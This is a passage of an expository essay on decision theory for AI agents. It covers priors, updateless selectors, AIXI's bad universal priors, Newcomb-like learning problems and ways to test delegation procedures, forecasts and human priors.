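Researchers who study induction, or predicting new observations from old ones, have a similar problem. In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved what are called the no-free-lunch theorems. Roughly, if every possible pattern is equally likely, all prediction methods do equally well on average on cases they have not yet seen. For example, three unseen digits, each 0 or 1, can form eight sequences. Whatever a method predicts for each digit, it is right in four of the sequences and wrong in the other four. It can beat chance only if some sequences are more likely than others and it favors those.

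Gilboa and Samuelson (2011), in *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that choose theories purely by how well they fit the data. Someone who sees the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 will probably expect 16, since each number is double the one before. But the formula

−(1/3)*n*⁴ + (7/2)*n*³ − (73/6)*n*² + 18*n* − 8

gives the same four numbers and then 7. The data cannot decide between these theories. We prefer the first because it is simpler, and we could have judged that before seeing any numbers. Gilboa and Samuelson call such a criterion subjective.

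In the basic model, an agent repeatedly predicts whether the next digit will be 0 or 1. For every theory that fits the past and predicts a 0, another fits equally well and predicts a 1. An agent that looks only at fit may therefore never do better than chance. If it also ranks the theories in advance and always uses the highest-ranked one that the data have not refuted, it will eventually reach the true theory. If the true theory is 40th on the list, the agent makes at most 39 mistakes. Many different rankings work, as long as the true theory is on the list.

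Gilboa and Samuelson's agent can start with a strange ranking of theories because each wrong prediction removes a theory. A selector can't rely on the same correction. An updateless agent may see that its prior was wrong and still follow the policy that the prior recommended. In a single counterfactual mugging, it may not even find out that the prior was wrong, because on heads it never sees what the predictor would have done on tails.

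A bad prior can do lasting harm even to an agent that updates on everything it observes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealized agent that no real computer could run. AIXI's prior is called universal because it gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could produce, usually more to those with shorter programs. AIXI updates on all its observations and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

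The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine, so there are many universal priors. For prediction, the choice among them is fairly harmless, because a different machine changes the limit on the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that there is no such guarantee for the actions AIXI chooses.

One of Leike and Hutter's examples is the dogmatic prior, a universal prior they constructed to give very high probability to a particular environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy, but never gives it any reward again once it deviates, which they call going to hell. The policy can be any that a computer can carry out, however foolish.

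Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the prior makes the hell environment 100 times as likely as the normal mixture of environments. The agent then believes that deviating has about a 99% chance of sending it to hell, so it expects a reward of at most 0.0099 from deviating. If it expects 0.02 from following the policy, it will keep following it, even if another policy would earn close to 1. Its observations cannot correct this belief, because both hypotheses predict the same observations as long as it follows the policy. It will deviate only if the reward it expects from the policy falls below 0.0099.

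The choice of prior can make AIXI do almost as well or as badly as any computable policy. Another of Leike and Hutter's priors makes an agent with a finite lifetime indifferent between all its actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops a limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

These priors are contrived. Leike and Hutter speak of "unlucky or adversarial" choices and admit that the machine behind the indifferent agent is unnatural. Their results show that a prior can allow for every possibility and still be disastrous, but not that a sensible-looking prior would go wrong.

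Making the agent explore is a partial remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as though it were true. An agent with a dogmatic prior would eventually deviate and find that hell did not exist. If hell did exist, the agent would find out too late to avoid it. Exploration also doesn't help an agent that has seen the coin land heads and wonders whether the predictor would have rewarded it on tails, because neither paying nor refusing would reveal what would have happened.

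### Choosing the prior by a rule for ignorance

A general rule of choice might supply a prior when the data cannot. In *Taking risks and picking posteriors*, Pettigrew suggests choosing a prior the way some decision theorists choose between bets when they have no idea of the odds. They list each option's possible results from best to worst, give each place in the list a fixed weight, and choose the option with the highest weighted total. Abraham Wald's maximin rule puts all the weight on the worst result, and Leonid Hurwicz's rule divides it between the best and the worst. Pettigrew allows any set of weights that add up to one. His options are the possible priors, and each prior's results are its accuracy in each possible world.

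One common measure of accuracy penalizes a probability by the square of its error. In the case of the two predictors, giving the honest predictor 70% scores −0.09 if the predictor is honest and −0.49 if it is a fraud. Let *w* be the weight the rule puts on the better of the two scores. The best prior under the rule is 50% if *w* is one half or less, but if *w* is greater, *w* and 1 − *w* are tied for best.

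The weights express an attitude to risk. An agent that puts 95% of the weight on the better result is gambling on being very accurate, so the rule lets it give honesty a probability of either 95% or 5%. It pays if it chooses 95% and refuses if it chooses 5%. A cautious agent has to choose 50%, which gives paying an expected value of $200. Once it has chosen that prior, its caution no longer affects the decision, because expected value is neutral about risk. If it had applied maximin directly to the expected payoffs, it would have compared a worst case of −$50 for paying with $0 for refusing, and refused.

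Pettigrew recognizes a version of this tension. Someone who uses risk-sensitive weights to choose a prior has reason to keep using a risk-sensitive rule afterwards, and one of the main arguments for updating in the usual way then fails. He relies instead on a different argument, which he developed with Ray Briggs. If an agent's prior and its plan for updating do not fit together in the usual way, some other pair of prior and plan is certain to be more accurate overall. He concludes that one should choose the prior by his rule and then update as usual.

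He also tried applying the rule to the prior and the updating plan together, but the priors it permitted then depended on what the agent might later learn. In one example with four possible worlds, an agent that would learn one of two things and an agent that would learn one of three had no permitted prior in common. A selector rarely knows what its executor will learn, so it could not use this version of the rule without further assumptions.

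### What restricted classes allow

Soto's argument rules out a method that succeeds in every environment, but not one that provably does well in a large class of environments that excludes the worst cases. The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor has tried to describe such a class, using what they call influence measures.

An influence measure describes how much the agent's action in one situation changes the probability of what happens in another. If switching actions in situation B would change the probability of some event in situation A by 3 percentage points, the influence of B on A is 0.03. This number is well defined only if the size of the change doesn't depend on what the agent does elsewhere. Diffractor calls environments with this property locally affine.

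In the mugging, if the predictor is honest, paying on heads raises the probability of getting the $1,000 on tails from 0 to 1, so the influence is 1. If the predictor is a fraud, the influence is 0. For an agent that is unsure, the expected influence is *h*. The probability of tails is one half, so being willing to pay is worth 0.5 × *h* × $1,000 = $500*h*, while the payment costs $50 on average. This gives the same 10% threshold as before. The influence measure makes clear what the agent needs to know, but the agent's value for *h* still comes from its prior.

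Diffractor mainly wanted to know whether an updateless agent would be stuck forever with foolish decisions made at the start. As a rough guide, the agent should do what is best for its current situation when that situation's probability is greater than its influence on the start. When the influence is greater, the agent tends to defer to its original plan.

If the agent's prior, much like the dogmatic prior, contained a world that rewarded one policy and harshly punished any deviation, the agent would defer everywhere, because its actions would seem to have a large influence on the start wherever it was. Observation could not correct this, because the agent could always believe that its situation was merely hypothetical and that the punishment would fall elsewhere.

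In the stricter version of Diffractor's class, this cannot happen. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so if separate actions each shift it by 3 percentage points, there can be at most 33 of them. More generally, the influences on any one event add up to at most 1. An agent following the rough guide defers only in situations whose probability is smaller than their influence. The probabilities of those situations therefore add up to at most 1, so the expected number of times the agent defers to its original plan is at most one. It might still defer repeatedly in a series of events it had thought very unlikely.

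Soto says that other, unpublished work by Diffractor similarly suggests that updateless policies are not too hard to compute and do well in the long run, provided there is not too much information that would be harmful to learn. He compared such information to traps in learning theory, which can permanently harm an agent that explores. If harmful information is rare in the situations an agent actually meets, his argument against a universal rule matters much less in practice. But theorems about environments where harmful information is rare cannot establish that it is rare in those situations.

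The class also leaves some difficulties in place. In one of Diffractor's examples, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster for a reward of 1. The monster is prepared, and wins, with the same probability *p* that the agent fights. The expected reward is

0.5(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.5*p* − *p*²,

which is highest when the agent fights a quarter of the time. The probabilities meet the condition, but the value of fighting still depends on how often the agent would fight. It has to consider its whole policy and cannot choose each action separately.

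Diffractor later distinguished between observations that an agent can plan for and those that it cannot. An agent can decide in advance what to do if it rains, but to choose a good plan it has to estimate what each plan would achieve, and these estimates are themselves new information. Planning for them as well requires still more estimates. Diffractor devised an algorithm for responding to such information and proved that, by the agent's own estimates, adding a little of the algorithm to any other method helps at least as much as adding a little of any rival. The proof needed assumptions that Diffractor found worryingly strong, and the algorithm did not work when combined directly with a logical inductor.

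Demski and colleagues asked instead whether an updateless agent would want to remain as it is. They say an agent's properties tile if its earlier stages don't want to change them in its later ones. Their first theorem concerns Dai's second theory, in which the agent compares whole policies. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning the agent's payoff depends on its behavior, not on how it is built or how it thinks. Every policy that involves self-modification then has a counterpart that produces the same outward behavior without it. The two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

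This is harder to prove for an agent that chooses one action at a time, as in Dai's first theory. Such an agent may take $10 on heads only because it expects to take $10 on tails, so it would have a reason to turn itself into an agent that compares whole policies. Demski and colleagues had to assume that such coordination problems don't occur. They then replaced that assumption with several narrower ones about what the agent believes about its own choices, and limited each self-modification to a single future action.

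All of these theorems take the agent's prior as given. Suppose one agent thinks there is a 15% chance that the predictor who wants $100 is honest, while another thinks the chance is 5%. By its own prior, the first agent values paying at $25, so it pays. The second values paying at −$25, so it refuses. In a fair world, neither wants to change itself. The theorems show that each agent is stable, but not which has the better prior.

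Demski and colleagues see the prior as a serious problem for agents that are uncertain about mathematics. They call such an agent's early beliefs "terrible", and would like it to act as though it had updated unless it sees a good reason not to. For uncertainty about events, they say this should happen roughly when what the agent does after one observation has almost no effect on how likely the other observations are or on how well it does after them. For mathematics, it is unclear what should count as an observation, since thinking for longer changes many beliefs at once. They suggest some further conditions on the early beliefs, but have not proved that these would be enough. Demski's earlier work with Soto produced an updateless theory for such agents, but the theory did not lead to a tiling theorem, and the 2025 paper calls it "not a very good one".

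## Testing a delegation procedure on the situations an agent meets

Soto's argument is about rules that would work everywhere. In the same reply to Ngo, he granted that we can look at reality and discover that some kind of *f* tends to work better "in our distribution", the mix of situations we actually face. He said the same of delegation procedures in general, which set how long the selector thinks, what it may choose and how the agent uses the executor's knowledge. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto added that many practical solutions exist, "partly overfit" to circumstances we already know we are in. He could imagine them shrinking the problem to almost nothing, but was not sure he was that optimistic.

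Soto's concession suggests a test, though he did not describe one. The tester lists the kinds of situation the agent may meet, estimates how common each kind is and what is at stake in it, and works out each procedure's average payoff over the whole mix. The tester then checks the winner on situations not used to choose it, because a procedure can win by luck, and this becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows.

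### Scoring three selectors

Suppose an agent meets two kinds of situation. In strategic situations, such as the mugging, it does better if its action does not depend on some fact it will learn. In ordinary situations, it does best by using everything it knows. The agent can have an early, middle or late selector. The late selector runs for so long that it always makes the choice an agent would make using all its information, so we can use its score as the zero point.

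Compared with the late selector, the early one gains $450 in each strategic situation, as a payer does in the mugging. But its beliefs are poor, and it loses $50 in each ordinary situation. The middle selector has already learned some of what it should ignore, so it gains only $300 in a strategic situation, but its better judgement limits the loss in an ordinary one to $10. These figures are invented. If a share *s* of all situations are strategic, the average scores are:

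early: 450*s* − 50(1 − *s*) = 500*s* − 50

middle: 300*s* − 10(1 − *s*) = 310*s* − 10

late: 0

The middle selector beats the late one when *s* is above 1/31, or about 3.2%. The early selector overtakes the middle one at 4/19, or about 21.1%.

| Share of strategic situations | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$45.00 | −$6.90 | $0 |
| 5% | −$25.00 | $5.50 | $0 |
| 10% | $0 | $21.00 | $0 |
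| 20% | $50.00 | $52.00 | $0 |
| 30% | $100.00 | $83.00 | $0 |

A tester who is sure only that the share lies between 5% and 20% can still choose the middle selector. This requires much less than having the right prior about every predictor. But the result depends on which procedures are tested. If the share is 15% and the tester compares only the early and late selectors, the early one wins, although the middle one would have earned more.

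A small sample can also mislead. Suppose the true share of strategic situations is 5%, and the tester scores the selectors on 100 situations drawn at random. There is a 26% chance that the sample will include three or fewer strategic situations, which would put the late selector ahead. Choosing it would cost the agent $5.50 per situation on average. The chance that two independent samples of 100 would both favor the late selector is about 7%.

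### Rare situations and high stakes

Suppose an agent has met only ordinary situations and wants to conclude that the share of strategic ones is below 1/31, or about 3.2%, so that it can safely use the late selector. If the share were exactly 1/31, the probability of meeting *n* ordinary situations in a row would be (30/31)ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when *n* is 92. So 92 independent ordinary situations in a row would put the share below the threshold with 95% confidence. An agent that meets ten situations a day could finish the test in ten days.

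But suppose the middle selector gains $300,000 in each strategic situation instead of $300. It is then the better choice even if only one situation in 30,001 is strategic. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 90,000 ordinary situations in a row, or nearly 25 years at ten a day. The number needed is roughly three times the ratio of the gain in a strategic situation to the loss in an ordinary one, so a record long enough to settle the choice when the gain is small may be almost useless when it is large.

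The calculation also assumes that the situations are independent. Ninety-two dealings with one shopkeeper are mostly evidence about that shopkeeper, and provide little evidence about the situations the agent will meet in another town.

The agent also has to recognise a strategic situation when it meets one. In the mugging, an agent that would have refused to pay may never learn that it missed $1,000 on tails unless the predictor tells it. An agent with a late selector could therefore miss many rewards and record those situations as ordinary.

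Jesse Clifton and a co-author raise a related difficulty for the idea that we should do whatever has worked well in the past. They argue that we have observed only proxies for outcomes such as whether an intervention on an advanced AI system led to a catastrophe, so we need further assumptions to infer the outcomes themselves. They also point out that the results supporting the idea assume an unlimited number of attempts, whereas some events permanently prevent later choices. We cannot collect the 90,000 cases if the first serious mistake ends the series.

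A tester could create rare situations, for example in a simulation, and measure each selector's gains and losses there. This would help estimate the payoffs but not the share, because the tester decides how often each situation appears. The share would have to come from records or human forecasts, and the accuracy of such forecasts is a separate question.

### Simple rules on 56 sets of data

Researchers have run large tests of this form on procedures for prediction. In *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2016), Marcus Buckmann and Özgür Şimşek asked how much a decision maker loses by using a very simple rule instead of a powerful statistical method. Each problem was to use a few facts about two items to judge which ranks higher on some measure, such as which of two stocks will have the higher return. They used 56 public data sets on subjects from ecology to sport, each with between 17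 and 3,281 items.

They tested three simple rules. The first uses only the most reliable fact. The second, tallying, counts the facts that favor each of the two items and picks the item with more. The third, take-the-best, goes through the facts from most to least reliable and decides by the first one that differs between the items. They compared these rules with other methods, which included random forests, which combine many decision trees, and a form of linear regression that avoids extreme weights.

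Buckmann and Şimşek drew test pairs at random from each data set and trained the methods only on the remaining items. They repeated this 10,000 times for most methods. The averages for two of the simple rules and the most accurate rival were as follows.

| Training pairs | Data sets | Tallying | Take-the-best | Most accurate method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 69.4% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| 20 | 34 | 71.0% | 71.2% | 74.2% |
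| 50 | 19 | 72.7% | 73.9% | 76.0% |
| 90 | 14 | 73.9% | 75.8% | 77.7% |

On average, the best simple rule was never more than 3.7 percentage points behind the best method. The results were similar when mistakes counted more the further apart the two items were. Tallying and take-the-best each took 0.4 seconds to train and test once on all the data sets, while the slowest method took 283 minutes.

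This is encouraging evidence about ordinary situations for someone choosing a selector. A procedure that involves very little thinking may lose only a little, so the $10 or $50 in the example could be small in practice. But the study contained no strategic situations, because the facts in a data set do not depend on how anyone intends to predict them, so it provides no evidence about the gain in those situations.

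A ranking can also depend heavily on the design of the test. In the study, tallying did better than take-the-best with 10 training pairs but worse with 20 or more. In an earlier study, Buckmann and Şimşek had found tallying the most accurate method on very small samples, but it lost this position when they added stronger rivals. In an older test by other researchers on 20 data sets, take-the-best scored 72% and linear regression 68% when each numerical fact was reduced to "high" or "low", but both scored 76% with the exact numbers.

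Only 14 of the 56 data sets were large enough for 90 training pairs, so some of the apparent improvement in the average from 10 pairs to 90 may come from averaging over different data sets. The average also counts every data set equally, although a real decision maker would meet some kinds of problem far more often than others.

Results on individual data sets varied widely. *Simple Regression Models* (Lichtenberg and Şimşek, 2016) found the same when it compared methods for predicting a quantity on 60 data sets. No simple method did well on all of them, but for nearly every data set, at least one did. Something similar may be true of delegation procedures. If so, knowing that a good procedure exists for each kind of situation would not help an agent much unless it also knew which kind it was in.

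### When the payoff depends on the policy

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what happens when an agent learns from experience in situations that depend on its policy. They give the example of a system that recommends videos. A viewer may avoid a cat video because she knows watching it would fill her recommendations with cats. So a recommendation's success depends on the system's general policy as well as on the video.

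A value-based learner keeps an estimate of the reward for each action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, and it adjusts its estimates as rewards come in. This works well when rewards depend only on the agent's actions.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box is worth 5 and the closed box contains either 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the agent's policy but not its particular choice. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability *p*, the predictor fills it with probability *p*. The expected rewards are then:

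closed box alone: 10*p*

both boxes: 10*p* + 5

Whatever *p* is, a learner that compares the two actions finds that taking both boxes pays 5 more. It therefore takes both more often, which lowers *p* and leaves the closed box empty more often. The average reward is 5 + 5*p*, so it falls from a possible 10 per round towards 5, even though the learner always chooses the action that looks better.

Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward for an agent following that policy. They proved that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimates, any policy it settles on must be ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stopped exploring early could settle on taking only the closed box, because it would no longer find out that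 taking both paid more.

Learning sometimes leads an agent to the best policy. In Death in Damascus, Death has gone to whichever city he predicts the agent will be in, and the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. The agent gets 10 for avoiding him and nothing otherwise. Choosing each city half the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. Bell and colleagues also simulated a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, so the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. They ran at least 20,000 trials at each of many settings and found that learners that reduced their experimentation slowly enough reliably reached this policy.

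Bell and colleagues believe that some learners never settle on a policy in one game, though they have not proved it. The agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses each move as often as the agent does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock guarantees a draw, and no policy does better on average. But when the opponent always plays rock, the learner discovers that paper wins. It switches to paper, the opponent does too, and the learner then discovers that scissors wins. In simulations, the learners cycled through the moves in longer and longer cycles.

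As these results show, recording the reward for each action can mislead the tester of a delegation procedure. Paying in the mugging, for example, will look $100 worse than refusing. A fair comparison keeps each procedure unchanged for a whole series of situations, long enough for predictors to respond to it, and compares the average rewards. In the game with two boxes, an agent that always takes only the closed box then scores 10, and one that always takes both scores 5. Bell and colleagues note that earlier researchers gave learners values for whole policies and usually found that the learners learned the best policy they considered. This method is slow because a whole series provides only one score for one procedure.

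The study covers fairly simple learners, many of its results concern a single repeated choice, and convergence was often slow. Bell and colleagues chose examples that emphasise the effect of the policy. They think most real situations only partly resemble these examples. If so, ordinary learning may go wrong less often than the examples suggest.

### Which problems are fair

A tester who can choose any problems can make any procedure come out best. Suppose the world were full of rich eccentrics who give $1,000 to everyone who follows theory A and nothing to anyone else. Followers of theory A would do best, but we would not learn much about the theory. Decision theorists therefore often restrict comparisons to problems that are fair in the sense Demski and colleagues assumed, with payoffs that depend only on behavior. Under this restriction, a predictor may reward everyone who takes the closed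 box alone, but may not reward only those who chose it because it came last in the alphabet.

Whether a problem is fair depends on what counts as the agent's behavior. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an entry in an online reference work, gives two definitions. For an updateless theory, a problem is fair if the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any observation. For timeless decision theory, an earlier theory that updates on observations, the payoff may depend only on what the agent does given the observations it actually makes. Counterfactual mugging is fair by the first definition but unfair by the second, because the reward on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads.

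This can decide the result of a test in advance. If the tester accepts the narrower definition and removes every unfair problem, there may be no strategic situations left, in which case the late selector wins. The restriction may be reasonable for judging a theory in the abstract, but an agent can still meet predictors in the problems that the tester removed. If the aim is to find a selector that will do well, the test should weight each kind of situation by its frequency and stakes.

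The usual collection of puzzles is not a random sample either. *How can we compare decision theories?*, an early post on LessWrong, observes that many of the newer theories were developed mainly to correct causal decision theory's wrong answers to a few problems, including Newcomb's. Success on those problems is weak evidence for the new theories, because their inventors used the same problems to design them.

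Preston Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, objects to a narrow test on similar grounds. In Newcomb's problem, followers of evidential decision theory tend to end up far richer than followers of the causal theory, and may ask them why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Greene replies that this does not vindicate the evidential theory, because its success does not extend to other problems. He still takes success seriously as a standard, but wants a theory to succeed on a wider range of problems.

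Defenders of taking both boxes also reply that the predictor gives better options to people who will take one box, and that those who take both do the best they can with worse options. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* likewise rejects judging an agent's rationality by how well it fares. One can accept this and still prefer to be, or to build, an agent that takes one box. The payoff test can help with that practical choice even if it doesn't help settle the dispute about rationality.

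### How common are strategic situations?

Opinions on how often strategic situations arise range from never to nearly always. Much of the debate concerns Newcomb-like problems. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* defines these as cases where a choice is correlated with the outcome in some way other than through its direct physical consequences. It suggests voting as perhaps the most realistic example, because some other voters probably think much as you do.

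Nate Soares, an AI researcher, argued in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* that most problems people face are of this kind. Other people constantly pick up information about how we make decisions from first impressions, facial expressions and habits, and act on it. When Soares needed several team leaders at Google to approve a project, he tailored his pitch to what he thought would appeal to each of them. He was acting on his predictions of their decisions, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem.

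One of his examples is a job interview. A candidate who seems confident gets the job, worth $100,000, whatever they do in the interview, while one who seems shy doesn't get it and loses $10 in embarrassment if they act boldly. Once the interviewer has formed an impression, acting timidly is never worse and sometimes better. But people who will act timidly tend to seem shy beforehand.

The impression need not be very accurate. Suppose the candidate's manner matches their later behavior with probability *q*. Boldness is worth $100,000*q* − $10(1 − *q*) and timidity $100,000(1 − *q*), so boldness is better if *q* is above about 50.0025%. If the job were worth only $10, *q* would have to be above two thirds. The same slight leak of information can therefore change which choice is better in one situation and have no effect in another.

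Soares conceded that in many situations other people's knowledge of us does not affect our payoffs enough to matter. He also thought that people usually handle the situations that do matter quite well, because they care about honor, fairness and their reputation. So even if most situations are Newcomb-like, a delegation procedure may make a large difference in only a small share of them.

Several readers thought Soares had overstated his case. One said his definition was too broad, because a signal may be correlated with a decision yet stay the same when the person's disposition changes. Another imagined someone who intends to keep a promise when others judge their face, but later hears a new argument for breaking it. Their earlier expression could not have reflected that argument. A third doubted that such cases call for a new decision theory, since an ordinary agent with a good understanding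 of reputation might do just as well.

In a talk called *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, Ray Briggs argued that the main decision theories rarely disagree about realistic cases, and that when they do, one can often deal with the case by changing other parts of the problem description, without settling which theory is right. *Against Newcomb* (2025) goes further and criticizes an earlier attempt on LessWrong to find Newcomb-like problems in everyday life. It argues that the philosopher Terry Horgan's version of the problem makes better sense as a decision problem but can never occur in the real world.

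Soto's position is closer to Soares's. He accepts that we will almost certainly never meet counterfactual mugging itself, but says that equivalent situations are the norm when agents bargain strategically. For example, two drivers might be heading towards each other, each wanting the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and swerves if necessary, will avoid a crash but can be bullied by anyone who foresees this. Committing to going straight prevents the bullying, but causes a crash if the other driver has made the same commitment.

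A reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* was not convinced by the case for being updateless about mathematics. The reader proposed that agents be updateless about observations but use the results of all their computations, and accept the occasional loss. The reader saw no reason to expect many muggings that depend on a digit of pi, and asked for a realistic bargaining case in which ignoring a computation helps. Soto answered that nobody can be sure other agents won't exploit what they learn by thinking, since those agents may start from very different priors.

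The reader's question matters for the choice of *f*. Most of Soares's examples involve people judging one another's character from what they see. These examples support keeping promises and being trustworthy, but an agent can do both while thinking about mathematics for as long as it likes. A slow *f* helps only when the agent benefits from ignoring something it would have worked out between day *f*(*n*) and day *n*. Such cases could be a tiny share of the situations an agent meets, even if Soares is right about everyday life.

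Another of Soto's readers pointed out that such commitments help an agent only if others can predict it better than chance, and that an agent can make itself expensive to predict. In the mugging, the predictor has at most $1,000 at stake and would presumably spend only a fraction of that on prediction. Accurate predictions may therefore be most common where the stakes are high or the agent is simple, so a tester cannot estimate their frequency separately from the stakes.

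### Who sets the payoff?

People who agree on the mix of situations could still disagree about what makes one procedure better than another, so anyone comparing procedures must first say what "better" means. Soto says there is no objective measure for comparing decision theories. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* takes the same view, and likens arguing about the best theory to arguing about the best programming language, not to arguing about the chemical structure of benzene.

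In the mugging, the policy of paying scores $450 if the tester starts counting before the toss, and −$100 if the tester starts when the predictor asks for money. By choosing when to start, the tester has already adopted or rejected the updateless point of view. Soto similarly objected to the hope that agents would avoid conflict by using the correct decision theory, arguing that one cannot rely on a decision theory to decide which decision theory is correct.

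A long series of muggings reduces the disagreement. After 100 of them, an agent that always pays can expect to be $45,000 ahead, and this shows up in its bank balance no matter when the tester starts counting. The disagreement remains for situations that occur only once.

The tester must also decide whether to judge selectors by their average payoff. Soto compares an updateless agent to a gambler who bets heavily on the accuracy of its prior. Gamblers who maximise their expected wealth tend to go broke sooner than those who limit their bets. In the example with three selectors, suppose that 25% of situations are strategic. The early selector then has the best average, $75 against $67.50 for the middle one. But if the agent starts with $500 and must stop when it runs out of money, the early selector will ruin it if the first ten situations are all ordinary, a 5.6% chance. With the middle selector,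 the first 50 would all have to be ordinary, and the chance of that is less than one in a million. A tester who cares about survival may reasonably prefer the middle selector.

Some payoffs also depend on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which nobody can observe. Two testers with the same records may still disagree about whether a predictor is honest or a fraud, so one may give the policy of paying a score of $450 and the other a score of −$50.

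Soto considered a disagreement of this sort between two agents who are deciding together whether to act. They want a third agent to do something in return, but disagree about how strongly their action would be evidence that it will. One might give the third agent a 90% chance of cooperating if they act and a 30% chance if they do not. They can test only one of these predictions, because they will either act or not.

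He proposed that the two agents compare the methods behind their estimates. Each method also makes predictions about checkable mathematical questions, so the agents can see which method makes smaller errors on those and trust it on the question they cannot check. Putting both sets of methods into a single logical inductor would be better still, though it would take more computation. The inductor would start from the average of the two agents' priors and learn from everything that either agent has seen.

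Soto thought this was probably the best one could hope for in principle, but hard to carry out. It assumes that a method which works on checkable questions will also work on the others. Two methods could do equally well on every checkable question and still disagree about what would have happened otherwise. The comparison also takes computing time, and the agents may discover the third agent's decision along the way. Their action would then no longer be evidence about that decision, so they have to judge in advance when to stop.

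## Testing human priors against outcomes

Soto proposed testing two agents who disagree by seeing whose methods work on questions with known answers. We can test people the same way. Evolution, culture and experience have shaped the expectations that everyone brings to a question before looking at the evidence. This human prior is an obvious source of starting beliefs for a selector, since whoever designs an agent already has one. We can check it on many subjects, because there are records of how long men live, how much films earn and which forecasts came true.

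### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. A common measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score. For each event, take the difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square it. The score is the average over all *n* events:

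(1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, points out that a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose that six out of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 80% each time has a squared error of 0.04 on each of the six and 0.64 on each of the other four, for an average of 0.28. One who said 60% each time has errors of 0.16 and 0.36, for an average of 0.24. Saying 50% each time would have given an average of 0.25, which is better than the first forecaster's.

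She could not have improved her expected score by exaggerating. If she believes an event has probability *q* but says *p*, she expects a score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term depends on what she says, and it is smallest when she says what she believes.

The forecaster who said 60% was perfectly calibrated, but she gave all ten events the same probability. Another forecaster might say 80% for five of them and 40% for the other five. If four of the first group and two of the second happen, this forecaster is just as well calibrated and scores 0.20. Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score has three parts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a comparison of language models with prediction markets, lists them as calibration, uncertainty and resolution. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from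 unlikely ones, and higher resolution lowers the score.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

A forecaster's total score can hide a serious error. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) imagine someone who gives heads a probability of 50% on every toss of an unknown coin. Her total on the Brier scale is 0.25 whether 100 tosses produce 50 heads or 100. That score comes entirely from uncertainty in the first case and entirely from calibration error in the second, so a tester should look at these components as well as the total.

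### Simulating data from a prior

Scoring a prior requires outcomes, and many of the situations that worry the person choosing the prior have none. A tester can still run a prior predictive check, which requires only the prior, by simulating data from it and judging whether the data look possible.

In one version of the mugging, the predictor uses a biased coin and every bias is equally likely. To check this prior, a tester picks a bias at random, simulates 20 tosses, and repeats this many times. All 20 tosses land the same way in about two runs out of 21, compared with one in 524,288 for a fair coin. Anyone who has tossed ordinary coins will see that the prior does not describe them, although it might suit a predictor who makes trick coins. The choice of prior can change the agent's policy, because an agent that is certain the coin is fair will pay even after 20 demonstration tosses all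 land heads.

A tester could check beliefs about strategic situations in the same way. If a selector believes 20% of situations are strategic and the agent meets ten situations a day, a simulated year will contain about 730 strategic ones. A designer who finds this absurd should reconsider either the 20% or the definition of "strategic".

The check compares one belief with the tester's other beliefs. It is good at exposing a number that someone wrote down without thinking through its consequences, but it will miss a mistake that all of the tester's beliefs share.

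### Films, poems and pharaohs

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, tested whether people's priors about everyday quantities match the real frequencies. They surveyed two groups of undergraduates, one of 208 and one of 142. Each student answered one question on each of five subjects, such as how long a poem is if a friend's favorite line is line 5, how much a film will gross in total if it has taken in $10 million so far, or how long a man who is now 18 will live. The researchers chose each starting value at random from five possibilities (the man's age, for example, was 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96) and told the students to answer by intuition, without complicated calculations.

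They then worked out the best possible prediction from real records. Let *t* be a man's age when we meet him and *T* the age at which he will die. By Bayes' rule,

P(*T* | *t*) ∝ P(*t* | *T*) × P(*T*).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior, P(*T*), is how common each life span is. P(*t* | *T*) is 1/*T* for any age up to *T*, assuming we are equally likely to meet the man at any point in his life. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the median of the resulting distribution as the best guess, so the man has an even chance of living longer than that.

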